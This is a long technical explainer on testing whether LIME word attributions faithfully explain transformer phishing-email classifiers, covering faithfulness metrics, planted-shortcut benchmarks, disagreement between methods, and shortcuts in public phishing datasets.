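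Removing whole sentences avoids broken grammar without needing a second model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME this way to explain text written by language models. For phishing, this could show which paragraph of a long email mattered. Sajad's email has only two sentences, so there are only four versions to test, and they couldn't show whether "identity" or "30 minutes" made the difference.

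### Is deletion a fair test?

There are good reasons to use deletion. The classifier does return those probabilities, and if removing "identity" from a text lowers the output, the output for that text depends on "identity". Hase and colleagues' argument about a single trained classifier supports this. Deletion also needs no second model and, unlike the attention mask, produces texts that somebody could send.

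The defence covers only claims about the masked emails, but the recipient wants to know about the complete one. An effect measured in the fragment "your. your legal." is real, but it doesn't help the recipient understand the verdict on a fluent threat. LIME's defenders can reply that the kernel addresses this by giving more weight to copies close to the original. It does reduce that fragment's weight to 0.02.

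The default kernel is too wide for that reply to work, though. For the example email, copies missing at most two of the 24 distinct words carry only 17 per cent of the total kernel weight, while copies missing five or more carry 66 per cent. At a width of 0.05, those shares change to 67 and 5 per cent, so the fit would depend mainly on text that looks like an email with a few typing errors. But a kernel that narrow also makes LIME's word weights noisier.

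A narrow kernel doesn't remove the problem entirely, because even one missing word can break a sentence. The developer can check a word that matters to the explanation by removing it in several ways. For "identity", that could mean deleting it, blocking attention to it, and trying a few ordinary words that fit in its place. If the phishing probability falls sharply every time, the result doesn't depend on one method of removal. If it falls only after deletion, the classifier may be reacting to the broken sentence.

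## How faithfulness is measured and what each measure can miss

Removing the word "identity" from one email in several ways tests one claim about one verdict. A developer who wants to know whether LIME is good enough for a whole mail service needs scores over many emails. Researchers can't compare an explanation directly with the network's reasoning, because nobody has a description of that reasoning. They instead test for things that should be true if the explanation is faithful, but an unfaithful explanation can pass some of those tests.

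### Local fidelity

Weighted R² compares the surrogate's errors with the total variation in the classifier's output, so the score depends on how much variation there is and where it comes from.

Suppose deleting words from Sajad's example email affects the model's output in two ways. Deleting any words lowers the probability steadily, by a total of 0.39 once the email is empty. Deleting both "confirm" and "identity" lowers it by a further 0.10, but deleting only one of them does not. The probability is then 0.99 for the full email and 0.50 for the empty one. At the default kernel width, LIME gives each of the two words a weight of about 0.052. Deleting either word alone lowers the probability by only 0.016, so the weight is more than three times too large, even though R² is 0.95.

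Without the steady decline, R² would drop to 0.57, although both weights would be wrong by the same amount. The decline adds variation that any linear model can fit, so the error on the two words becomes a smaller share of the total variation. A classifier that reacts strongly to gaps can therefore have a higher R² than one that reacts only to meaning.

R² can also be misleadingly low. If the probability stays between 0.98 and 0.99 in every masked email, R² may be close to zero even though the surrogate is never wrong by more than 0.01.

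Developers usually compute R² on the same masked emails they used to fit the linear model. This hardly matters with 5,000 masked emails and 24 distinct words, but with 100, Interpreto's default, a linear model with 24 weights would reach an R² of about 0.24 on pure noise. Computing R² on fresh masked emails corrects this inflation, but not the problem caused by the steady decline. Deleting each displayed word alone would reveal that problem. In the example, the score falls by 0.016 when a word is deleted, although LIME gives the word a weight of 0.052.

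### Removing or keeping the top words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations, proposed two measures that don't involve the surrogate at all:

comprehensiveness = p(email) − p(email without the top words)

sufficiency = p(email) − p(top words alone)

Here p is the probability of the class the classifier chose for the full email. If the top words drove the verdict, removing them should lower p a lot, and keeping only them should lower it very little. A good explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The developer has to choose how many words count as "top", so DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent.

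The example email has 24 distinct words, so rounding up gives 1, 2, 3, 5 and 12 words. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Top words | Probability without them | Fall | Probability with only them | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
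| Average | | 0.23 | | 0.27 |

About two-thirds of the comprehensiveness score comes from the last row, where half the email has been removed. Many users would look only at the top three words, which contribute very little to the score.

A deletion curve uses the same idea without fixed percentages. The developer removes the words one by one, from highest-ranked to lowest, and plots the probability. A smaller area under the curve is better. If the classifier returns 0.20 for an empty text, joining the points in the table gives an area of 0.44. A classifier that returned 0.70 for an empty text would have a larger area with the same explanation, so the area is meaningful only when compared with the area for a random ranking of the same email's words.

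Redundant words cause a worse problem. Suppose ten of the 24 words matter, and the classifier returns either 0.99 or 0. A correct ranking puts those ten first, while a poor one puts one of them first, then the 14 irrelevant words, then the other nine.

| | Any one of the ten is enough | All ten needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, correct ranking | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Comprehensiveness, poor ranking | 0 | 0.99 |
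| Sufficiency, correct ranking | 0 | 0.79 |
| Sufficiency, poor ranking | 0 | 0.99 |

When any one of the ten words is enough for the verdict, the correct ranking gets a comprehensiveness of only 0.20, because removing five of them changes nothing. When the classifier needs all ten, even the poor ranking scores 0.99, because removing its first word reverses the verdict. Sufficiency has the opposite problem: it favors the poor ranking when one word is enough and penalizes the correct ranking when all ten are needed. A developer who reports only one of the two measures could therefore fail to notice that an explanation omits nine of the ten words that matter. An average over many emails reflects how redundant the emails are as much as how faithful the explanations are.

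Different removal measures can also contradict each other. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites research in which the explanations that reversed the verdict with the fewest deletions sometimes had the worst sufficiency.

All these measures give the classifier text with missing words, which it may never have seen in training. How the developer removes the words can change the result considerably. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested explanations of small language models that return probabilities without writing any text. On one task, judging how two sentences are logically related, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.663 when Delaunay deleted the words, compared with 0.195 for a random ranking. When Delaunay replaced them with a mask placeholder instead, LIME's score fell to 0.577 and the random ranking's rose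 to 0.297. LIME's lead over the random ranking shrank by 40 per cent, partly because even placeholders in random positions disturbed the model.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of removing words to within a stated tolerance and the model saw text with such gaps during training. By this definition, a removal score cannot show that LIME is faithful to a phishing detector unless the detector was trained on masked emails, which ordinary fine-tuning does not include.

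### Planting a shortcut

A developer can make the classifier rely on something known instead of guessing what it relies on. In an early version of this approach, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to product reviews, each of which predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests that looked equally accurate on validation data but differed in accuracy by at least five percentage points on the test data. A simulated user who rejected predictions based on the artificial features picked the better forest more often with LIME than with a method that removes one word at a time.

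Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with BERT. They used short sentences from film reviews, full-length film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. To each training set they added 20 per cent more examples, made by inserting invented tokens into existing texts and letting the tokens decide the label. They tested three kinds of rule:

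- **Single token:** one invented token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the token decides the label only if a further invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

For the rules with two tokens, they also scattered single tokens through ordinary examples, so that one token alone told BERT nothing.

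The researchers then checked that BERT had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, it was right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while a BERT trained on the original data was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Only the invented tokens in those texts could have led BERT to the correct labels, so a faithful explanation must rank them first.

Precision is the share of the planted tokens that appear at the top of the ranking, in first place for one token or in the first two places for a pair. Rank is the position of the lowest-ranked planted token. For example, if a developer planted a pair in Sajad's email and LIME ranked one token first, "your" second and the other token ninth, precision would be 0.5 and rank would be 9.

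The table gives the range of average precision over the three datasets, with 3,000 masked copies per text. The last column shows results for a simpler method that scores each token by the length of its gradient, which measures how strongly tiny changes in the token's vector affect the output.

| Planted rule | LIME, deleting words | LIME, unknown-word token | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 0.94–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.99 |
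| Token in context | 0.59–0.78 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Ordered pair | 0.58–0.74 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.96–1.00 |

LIME nearly always found a single token but often missed one of a pair. On full-length reviews with the token-in-context rule, deletion gave a precision of 0.78, but a reader would have had to read down to 96th place on average to find both tokens. With gradient length, reading to second place was enough. On the Wikipedia comments, LIME with deletion found the single token 94 per cent of the time when it used 3,000 copies but only 59 per cent when it used 100.

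Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they used shortcuts that contradicted the review's original label. This suggests that LIME did not do poorly just because the review's own sentiment often agreed with the planted label, which would have meant that removing a token changed little.

If a phishing detector had learned to treat the word "Enron" as proof that an email is legitimate, LIME would probably show it. LIME could easily miss a shortcut made of two words, such as a company name together with a particular sign-off. Gradient length would be better for finding that kind of shortcut, but it requires access to the network's parameters and can't show whether a word moves the verdict toward "phishing" or "legitimate".

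The test by Bastings and colleagues used one trained network per dataset and rule, and the invented tokens overrode everything else in the text. Real phishing emails contain many weaker cues, so good results on one dominant token may not carry over to them. The known answer also covers only which tokens matter, so the test would not catch a word weight of the wrong size.

They didn't test redundant shortcuts, but Delaunay did. Delaunay prompted a model to mark a routine clinical note as needing immediate care if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt", and kept only the cases in which the model followed the instruction. KernelSHAP, one of the comparison methods, fits a linear model to altered copies of the text, as LIME does, but gives the most weight to copies missing almost none or almost all of their words.

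| Rule in the prompt | LIME | Deleting one word at a time | KernelSHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both of two words needed | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Either of two words enough | 0.89 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Any of three words enough | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The figures are precision scores. They are consistent with the theory that each of three redundant words gets a LIME weight of only about 0.17 at the default kernel width, which is small enough to be lost in noise. KernelSHAP does better because its copies of the text with almost all the words removed show that each code word is enough by itself to produce the verdict.

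The samples are small, though. The last row is based on 28 results from 12 test cases. A random ranking would not normally find 40 per cent of three words in a whole note. The models also got the rule from a prompt instead of learning it in training, so DistilBERT might behave differently.

### Benchmarks on fine-tuned transformers

The two best-known benchmarks that include LIME and BERT give conflicting results on LIME. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights and simple gradients on five tasks, using BERT with a small recurrent network on top. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all five, and its comprehensiveness was three to seven times that of a random ranking. On film reviews it scored 0.187, against 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for the random ranking. But attention agreed much better with the words that people had marked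 in those reviews, so choosing the most plausible method would have meant choosing the one with the lowest comprehensiveness of the three.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT five times on each of three tasks. They masked from 0 to 100 per cent of the tokens in steps of 10 percentage points, starting with the highest-ranked. They then measured the area under the curve of classification performance, where a smaller area counts as more faithful.

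| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Masking one word at a time | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient times input, by length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |

LIME scored better than chance on sentence pairs and tweets, though below gradients, and worse than chance on film reviews. The film-review result is weaker evidence against LIME than it looks. LIME's score varied by 13.7 points between the five trained networks, and even the best method in the comparison scored 49.1, practically the same as a random ranking. There were only 199 test reviews, and they averaged 835 tokens while BERT accepts 512, so the ends of many were probably cut off. Atanasova and colleagues also list a single random score per dataset for three kinds of network, although that score should differ between them.

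Both benchmarks used the same collections of film reviews and sentence pairs, yet gradients scored lower than LIME in one and higher in the other. The studies removed words differently, measured different outputs and may have turned gradients into word scores in different ways. How gradients are turned into word scores can alone decide the result. In the planted-shortcut tests with BERT, scoring words by the length of the gradient gave a precision of at least 0.87, while scoring them by the average of its components never gave more than 0.46.

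More recent work hasn't settled the matter. On the smallest model Delaunay tested (0.8 billion parameters), LIME and KernelSHAP had almost the same comprehensiveness on sentence pairs (0.663 and 0.658), but KernelSHAP had the better deletion curve (0.197 against LIME's 0.238). Delaunay also fitted KernelSHAP to log-odds instead of probabilities. Across four models, this version was significantly better on comprehensiveness measured in log-odds, but not on comprehensiveness measured in probabilities. A benchmark can therefore favour a method that uses the same scale.

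*DeepFaith* (2025) compares explanation methods, including LIME, on transformer classifiers and reports that its own method did best on film reviews. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) tests explanations of DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which many phishing detectors use, but leaves LIME out. A phishing team can't tell from these benchmarks how faithful LIME is to the team's own classifier.

### Agreement between methods

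Developers often run a second explanation method and are reassured if it picks the same words. Bastings and colleagues show that this check can be unreliable, using a film review that mentions Eastwood. For the same BERT verdict, gradient length gave the name the highest score of any token, LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling one.

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) measured disagreements between explanation methods on DistilBERT. They explained 500 texts from each of five datasets with LIME, using 1,000 altered copies per text, and with several other methods. They compared the word rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between LIME and Integrated Gradients, τ averaged 0.29 on short film-review sentences and 0.11 on longer reviews.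 The 24 distinct words of the example email form 276 pairs, so a τ of 0.29 would mean that the two methods put about 178 pairs in the same order, compared with 138 expected by chance.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Most words in an email matter little, so their order near the bottom of the list is mostly noise, but τ counts those pairs as much as the ones at the top. Neely and colleagues add that different rankings may all be faithful, each describing a different part of what the model does. In the "either" example, the three figures for "confirm" are all correct but measure different things. Deleting the word alone lowers the output by 0, LIME gives it 0.36, and KernelSHAP would give it 0.50.

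Agreement between explanation methods doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a fault. LIME, KernelSHAP and single-word deletion all run the classifier on incomplete text, so if it reacts oddly to missing words, all three can be wrong in the same way. Neely and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Camburu and colleagues that LIME and SHAP both tended to give the top rank to a token with zero contribution.

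The planted-shortcut experiments include an even clearer case. With BERT, multiplying each gradient by its input gave the same precision as running Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline in each of the nine tests, with scores ranging from 0.29 to 0.59. These two methods agreed almost completely but were often wrong, while gradient length disagreed with them and was nearly always right, so a majority vote would often have picked the wrong words.

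Disagreement is slightly more informative. If two methods claim to measure the same thing but get different answers, at least one must be wrong, although the disagreement doesn't show which. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared methods on data about criminal defendants and borrowers, and suggests that disagreement may increase with the complexity of the model. Neely and colleagues found the same pattern in text, where the average τ, leaving attention aside, was 0.43 for an older recurrent network but 0.11 for DistilBERT.

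Averaging LIME's score with another method's doesn't show which is right. If LIME gives "termination" −0.03 and the other method gives it +0.03, the average is 0, which suggests that the word has no effect, though neither method found that. Averaging repeated LIME runs works because their random errors scatter around one value and cancel out. The errors of two different methods don't share a centre, so the average may be further from the truth than the better of the two scores. To find out which sign is right, the developer has to delete "termination" and see how the model's probability changes.

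### A test protocol for a phishing classifier

No published benchmark uses the developer's own classifier, emails and LIME settings, so the developer has to run the tests. A reasonable plan would use 600 emails that the classifier has not trained on, 300 phishing and 300 legitimate, including some that it misclassifies. The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If LIME's lead over a random ranking in comprehensiveness has a standard deviation of 0.3 across emails, detecting an average lead of 0.05 with 80 per cent probability takes about 280 emails. The developer can replace the assumed 0.3 with the standard deviation measured in a pilot run on 50 emails.

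| Test | What the developer computes | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | Fall in probability when the developer deletes each displayed word alone | The word's LIME weight |
| Local fidelity | R² and average error on fresh masked emails | An R² of 0, the score for always predicting the average |
| Removing and keeping top words | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with deletion and with the attention mask | 20 random rankings of the same email |
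| Planted shortcuts | Precision and rank on a retrained copy of the classifier | Random rankings and gradient length |

At its default setting, LIME runs the classifier three million times for 600 emails. The removal tests, with 20 random rankings, five list lengths and two ways of removing words, add only about 240,000 runs, so there is little reason to skip the random baseline or rely on a single random draw.

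The developer should plant three kinds of shortcut, because LIME's results differ widely between them: a single token, a pair of tokens that works only together, and two tokens that are each enough alone. The developer must first check, as Bastings and colleagues did, that the retrained copy is nearly perfectly accurate on emails with the shortcut and that the original classifier performs at chance on the same emails. Strictly speaking, the results apply only to the copy, but they show whether LIME, with these settings, can find a known cause in a network of this type trained on this kind of email.

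The developer should set the passing thresholds before seeing any results and report phishing and legitimate emails separately, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. For legitimate emails, the developer should measure the fall in the probability of "legitimate". Results for long emails should also be reported separately, because LIME did poorly on long texts in several of these experiments. If LIME beats the random rankings with deletion but not with the attention mask, its advantage may come from how the classifier reacts to broken sentences. If LIME ranks the words well but its weights don't match the falls in probability from single deletions, the service could still show users the words but should leave out the weights.

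## What LIME has shown about published phishing detectors

Papers on phishing detectors seldom include tests like these. Most report an accuracy above 98 per cent and print LIME's word weights for a few emails as the reasons for the verdicts. Adeyemo, Emuoyibofarhe and colleagues (2026), whose detector reads both the text and the links in an email, write that LIME and perturbation analysis "reveal" which words drive its decisions. *Enhanced phishing payload detection using fine-tuned DistilBERT and XAI-based NLP models* uses LIME and SHAP to interpret a classifier with an accuracy of 98.52 per cent. A list of sensible words can't establish that those words drove the verdicts, but some papers print enough numbers for a reader to check part of that claim.

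### LIME beside a second method

Uddin and Sarker explained two emails that their DistilBERT classifier labelled phishing. One advertises cheap software, and the other reads "get a free 6 . 3 megapixel canon digital camera!" They used LIME and Transformers Interpret, a library that scores tokens with Integrated Gradients. These are some of the scores they print:

| Email | Word | LIME | Transformers Interpret |
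|---|---|---|---|
| Software | low | +1.76 | +0.77 |
| Software | price | +1.59 | +0.45 |
| Software | software | +1.26 | +0.10 |
| Software | neonate | −0.13 | +0.07 and +0.10 (two pieces) |
| Camera | get | +0.44 | +0.50 |
| Camera | free | +0.42 | +0.46 |
| Camera | digital | +0.37 | +0.02 |
| Camera | 6 | +0.05 | −0.10 |

The methods largely agree on the strongest words but disagree on how much "software" and "digital" matter, and on whether "neonate" and "6" count for or against phishing. Uddin and Sarker attribute the differences to the methods' different procedures and call both sets of results accurate. They didn't delete any of the words to see whether the verdict changed, so they assumed faithfulness rather than testing it. They also describe LIME as rearranging and adding words, which the LIME package never does.

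The two columns are in different units. LIME's 1.76 for "low" is too large to be a change in probability, so LIME almost certainly used the classifier's raw scores. The squares of the Transformers Interpret scores add up to 1 for each email, so the library has scaled them. Its +0.77 for "low" shows that the word had the largest share, but not how far it moved the verdict. Neither column is comparable with the 0.0542 for "your" in Sajad's LIME run.

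In the journal version, which appeared in March 2026 with Mahiuddin as a third author, Uddin and Sarker replaced DistilBERT with RoBERTa and reached 98.45 per cent accuracy. They also proposed LITA (LIME-Transformer Attribution), a hybrid of LIME and Transformers Interpret. According to the abstract, LITA gives more consistent insights and reduces the inconsistencies between the two methods, but the abstract gives no figures for LITA.

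Consistency would be weak evidence anyway, because blending two methods' scores reduces their disagreement without showing which is right. LIME would also dominate a simple average for the software email because its numbers are larger. A useful test of LITA would be to delete each method's top-ranked word from emails on which the two methods disagree and compare how far the probability falls.

The 2024 version has a separate problem, because Uddin and Sarker duplicated emails before splitting the data into training and test sets. The dataset contains about 11,300 legitimate emails and 7,300 phishing emails, and they repeated phishing emails until the two classes were equal. If they chose the copies at random, roughly half of the phishing emails in the test set had an identical copy in the training set.

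After the balancing, accuracy rose from 97.50 to 98.48 per cent. The classifier missed 24 of 2,240 phishing emails before it and 5 of 3,415 after. False alarms fell slightly, from 3.5 to 2.9 per cent, although they should have risen if balancing had only made the classifier more likely to answer "phishing". These results are consistent with the classifier recognising emails it had already seen. If it did, a rare string such as a web address could be enough for a verdict, and a faithful explanation would have to rank that string near the top.

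### One email in three versions

Sajad explained verdicts on the example email with LIME, using 1,000 masked copies of it instead of the default 5,000, and with SHAP and Integrated Gradients. He then edited the email twice, imitating the tricks phishers use to get past filters. The first version leaves out "security" and contains "acc0unt" and "reslt". The second leaves out "unauthorized" and contains "acount", "conffirm" and "$ervice". The table shows part of the results for the ordinary DistilBERT classifier.

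| | Original | First edited version | Second edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of phishing | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| LIME, "your" | +0.054 | +0.411 | +0.488 |
| LIME, "identity" | +0.035 | +0.160 | +0.213 |
| LIME, "to" | −0.027 | −0.146 | −0.143 |
| LIME, "account" as spelled | not in top ten | −0.133 | −0.241 |
| SHAP, "your" (both occurrences) | +0.054 | +0.059 | +0.080 |

The probability fell by 0.03 after the first edit, while LIME's weight for "your" became more than seven times as large. Sajad compared the lists by eye and did not calculate a measure of stability.

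Chance can't explain the jump of 0.36. The classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the surrogate's typical error is at most 0.5. By the rough formula, a weight estimated from 1,000 masked emails then has a standard error of at most 0.046. The jump is more than five times the standard error of a difference between two such weights.

The probability scale explains some of the increase in the weight of "your". Suppose that deleting the word always lowers the log-odds by the same amount and nothing else changes. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.936 lowers the log-odds by 1.9. The same drop in log-odds from a probability of 0.96 gives 0.78, so the weight would rise from 0.054 to about 0.18. Because the published probabilities are rounded, the weight could be as high as 0.33, but not 0.41. The edits also removed or damaged other signs of phishing. If those signs made "your" redundant in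 the original, losing them would raise its weight further.

SHAP's results make both of these explanations look incomplete. For the original email, SHAP's scores for the two occurrences of "your" add up to 0.054, the same as LIME's weight for the pair. After the first edit, they add up to only 0.059. If the verdict had come to depend much more on "your", SHAP's total should have jumped too. SHAP's text tool normally replaces removed words with mask tokens, whereas LIME deletes them. The jump in LIME's weight may therefore come partly from how the classifier handles fragments of an already misspelled email.

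Deleting "your" from the edited email and running the classifier once would help to settle this, but Sajad doesn't report such a run. If the LIME and SHAP scores are read as the effect of that deletion, LIME's weight implies a probability of about 0.55 and SHAP's scores imply about 0.90.

LIME's top ten words for the original email don't include "account", although SHAP ranks it fourth and Integrated Gradients eighth. The classifier may still use the word. The smallest weight on LIME's list is 0.012, so the weight for "account" is probably below that. With only 1,000 masked emails, a standard error of 0.009 is plausible, so "account" could easily have made the list in another run. For the classifier that Sajad hardened against misspellings, LIME ranks "account" second, at +0.10.

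The smallest weight on that list is an odd −0.012 for "termination". The word appears in four of the six LIME lists that Sajad prints for the two classifiers and three versions, and its weight is negative every time. The weight from a single run could be noise, but the repeated result suggests that LIME is measuring something real about how these classifiers respond to deletions. That doesn't establish whether "termination" lowers the probability in the complete email, and SHAP gives the word a small positive score both times it reaches SHAP's top ten.

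A person would take "acc0unt" as a sign of fraud, but LIME gives it a weight of −0.133, which means that the classifier rated masked copies containing it as less like phishing than copies without it, as a phisher would hope. This negative weight may well be faithful even though it seems implausible to a person, because a classifier that has rarely seen "acc0unt" and knows "account" from many phishing emails could believably respond this way.

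Sajad's second edit happens to test one of LIME's word weights. For the hardened classifier, LIME gave "unauthorized" a weight of +0.082 in the original email. The edited version omits that word and misspells three others, including "account", but the phishing probability fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, which is at most 0.02 allowing for rounding. The misspellings could have raised the probability and hidden a larger fall, but LIME gave "acount" a negative weight, which suggests that this misspelling lowered it. The +0.082 therefore probably greatly overstates how much "unauthorized" contributed to the verdict on the complete email.

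Sajad concludes that the hardened classifier's explanations are substantially more stable than the ordinary classifier's, but LIME's lists give little support for this. If a misspelled word counts as the same word, the ordinary classifier's list keeps seven of its original top ten words after the first edit and six after the second, while the hardened classifier's keeps six and then eight. LIME's weight for "your" in the hardened classifier's list also rises from 0.28 to 0.54 and then 0.69, though the classifier's probability barely changes. The hardening did clearly make the verdicts more robust. With 20 per cent of characters corrupted, the hardened classifier was right on 93.2 per cent of test emails and the ordinary one on 54.5 per cent, which is worse than labelling every email legitimate.

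"Your" comes first in all six lists. Sajad also prints LIME's top words for six other emails, with their signs but not their weights. Four of those emails contain "your", and in all four LIME lists it first and counts it towards phishing. One of these four is a genuine security alert that the classifier flagged with a probability of 0.59. Sajad attributes the mistake mainly to urgency cues and account warnings. But the alert's only urgent word, "immediately", isn't among the ten words LIME lists, while "your" occurs four times in the alert.

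The only scores for the explanations come from 30 volunteers who tried the system on emails of their choice. On average, they gave 4.34 out of 5 for whether the explanation helped them understand the result. Those ratings measure plausibility, and the volunteers could not check the explanations against the classifier.

### Different words, similar verdicts

In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi compared DistilBERT with a logistic regression trained on word and word-pair frequencies. They combined six public collections into a dataset of 82,255 emails, slightly more than half of them phishing, and tested both classifiers on three sets of emails.

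| Test emails | Logistic regression | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 16,451 held out from the same collections | 98.59% | 99.04% |
| 5,000 generated phishing emails | 85.04% | 88.98% |
| 275 emails altered to mislead classifiers | 64.00% | 63.64% |

The 275 altered emails come from earlier research that used programs to swap words for near-synonyms or change individual characters. Since 163 of them are phishing, a program that labelled every email as phishing would be right 59 per cent of the time, almost as often as either classifier.

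DistilBERT's 100 errors were mostly false alarms. It missed 15 of the 163 phishing emails but flagged 85 of the 112 legitimate ones. It had flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the unaltered legitimate emails from its own collections. Phishers have no reason to alter other people's legitimate mail, so the result is better evidence of how the classifier treats strange text than of how easily phishers can evade it.

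If a classifier tended to answer "phishing" whenever the wording was unnatural, LIME would give genuine signs of phishing too little weight, because masked emails are unnatural too. The evidence for this tendency isn't conclusive. Ahmed and Pourmoafi measured a 35-point fall in accuracy by comparing altered emails with different, unaltered ones. They don't report how the classifiers did on the 275 emails before alteration, so part of the fall may come from the change of source.

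They then used LIME and SHAP to explain selected altered emails and found no overlap between the two classifiers' top-ranked features. The logistic regression's top features included "click", "account", "http" and "thanks". DistilBERT's top features were spread across names and words that depend on context. A measure that traces attention through all six layers also pointed to special tokens and ordinary words rather than the usual phishing vocabulary.

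Yet the two classifiers gave the same verdict on 226 of the 275 altered emails (82 per cent). Both were right on 151 and both were wrong on 75. Ahmed and Pourmoafi take this to mean that different evidence led to similar failures.

They may be right, but the lists would also differ if the logistic regression's explanation were accurate and DistilBERT's were mostly noise. Anyone can compare the logistic regression's explanation with the model's coefficients. The same check is possible for *EXPLICATE* (2025), another phishing detector that applies LIME and SHAP to a logistic regression. DistilBERT has no such coefficients, so its list of names needs a separate test. Ahmed and Pourmoafi are more careful here than most, and treat the explanations as supporting evidence rather than proof of what caused the verdicts.

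### Shortcuts in the public collections

If a classifier had learned to recognise where an email came from, one would expect to find names in its explanations. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, studied the same six collections: Enron, Ling, SpamAssassin, CEAS 2008, Nazario and Nigerian Fraud. They trained two linear classifiers to guess which collection an email belonged to, and the better one was right 98 per cent of the time. Some collections consist mainly of one class (Nazario, for example, is made up of phishing emails), so a classifier that recognises the source can often predict the label.

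Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan inspected the features with the largest coefficients in their phishing detectors and masked selected ones to see how the detectors responded. The detectors relied partly on markers of particular collections, dates, web domains and email headers. These detectors are linear models, so their coefficients show which features they use, and LIME isn't needed.

A detector that relies on such features should do worse on a collection it hasn't seen. To measure this, Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan trained on five collections and tested on the sixth. They report the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of flagged emails that are phishing, with recall R, the share of phishing emails that the detector flags:

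F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Their logistic regression scored between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on which collection they left out of training, and their other linear classifier scored between 0.76 and 0.89. When Ahmed and Pourmoafi trained a similar logistic regression on all six collections and tested it on held-out emails from the same six, it scored 0.99. The setups differ in detail, but most of that gap is probably due to testing on an unfamiliar source. Detectors trained on a single collection were even less stable.

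Neither pair of researchers ran the leave-one-out test on a transformer. Sajad reports 99.4 per cent accuracy on the CEAS collection in what he calls cross-dataset validation, but he retrained the classifiers on CEAS emails before testing them on other CEAS emails. The result shows that the training method works on a second dataset, not that a detector trained on one collection works on another. Detectors built on larger models can also fail on new emails. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* studied why, using models more than a hundred times the size of DistilBERT, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

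Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025), in *E-PhishGen*, examined 100 papers on phishing email detection and found that most rely on the same eight datasets. Almost all the emails are in English, and apart from those in Nazario, most date from before 2010. When the researchers rebuilt a range of detectors, including ones based on BERT, nearly all did almost perfectly on emails from the dataset they had trained on and worse on other datasets. The detectors also did much worse on 16,616 new emails in three languages, which the researchers generated with a language model.

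The labels are also unreliable, because many of these datasets count ordinary spam as phishing. Pajola and colleagues give the example of a 2005 email offering a holiday and a Pentium PC. Uddin and Sarker's free-camera email is the same kind of message. The large weights on "get" and "free" in that email may faithfully describe a classifier that has learned to detect advertising. The mistake would be calling the verdict "phishing", which no explanation method can correct.

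Tracing a dataset's origin can be difficult. Pajola and colleagues followed one paper's reference to a page on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, that named no source. Only a user's comment identified the emails as Enron's. Uddin and Sarker's data also came from Kaggle. A developer who doesn't know that the legitimate half contains one company's office mail has no reason to question gas contracts or traders' names in an explanation.

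### When the odd word is the right answer

A faithful explanation of a phishing verdict has to reflect what the classifier learned from its training emails, which may differ from what readers expect from their own knowledge of phishing, such as "urgent", "verify" and "password". If dates and company names separate phishing from legitimate emails in the training data, the classifier will probably learn to use them. If it does, dates and names are the correct explanation, just as "Posting" was for the classifier that sorted texts about atheism and Christianity.

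Some shortcuts also look like reasonable evidence. For a legitimate email about a progress update, Sajad found that LIME's top words included "november", "monday", "update" and "team", all counting against phishing. For another, about a quarterly meeting, they included "report", "agenda" and "presentation". An analyst would probably accept these words as signs of routine business, but a classifier that had learned to recognise one American company's office mail would use them too, so the list can't show which of the two it has learned. Two of the words, "november" and "monday", are among the date words that Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan's detectors relied on.

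To test whether the classifier relies on the date, the developer could change or remove the date in the email, and add "Monday, November 1st" to some phishing emails. If the date alone makes the classifier rate phishing as legitimate, it has learned a shortcut. If the probabilities hardly change, LIME's weight for "november" came from the classifier's output on fragments of the email and is little help in explaining its verdict on the complete text.

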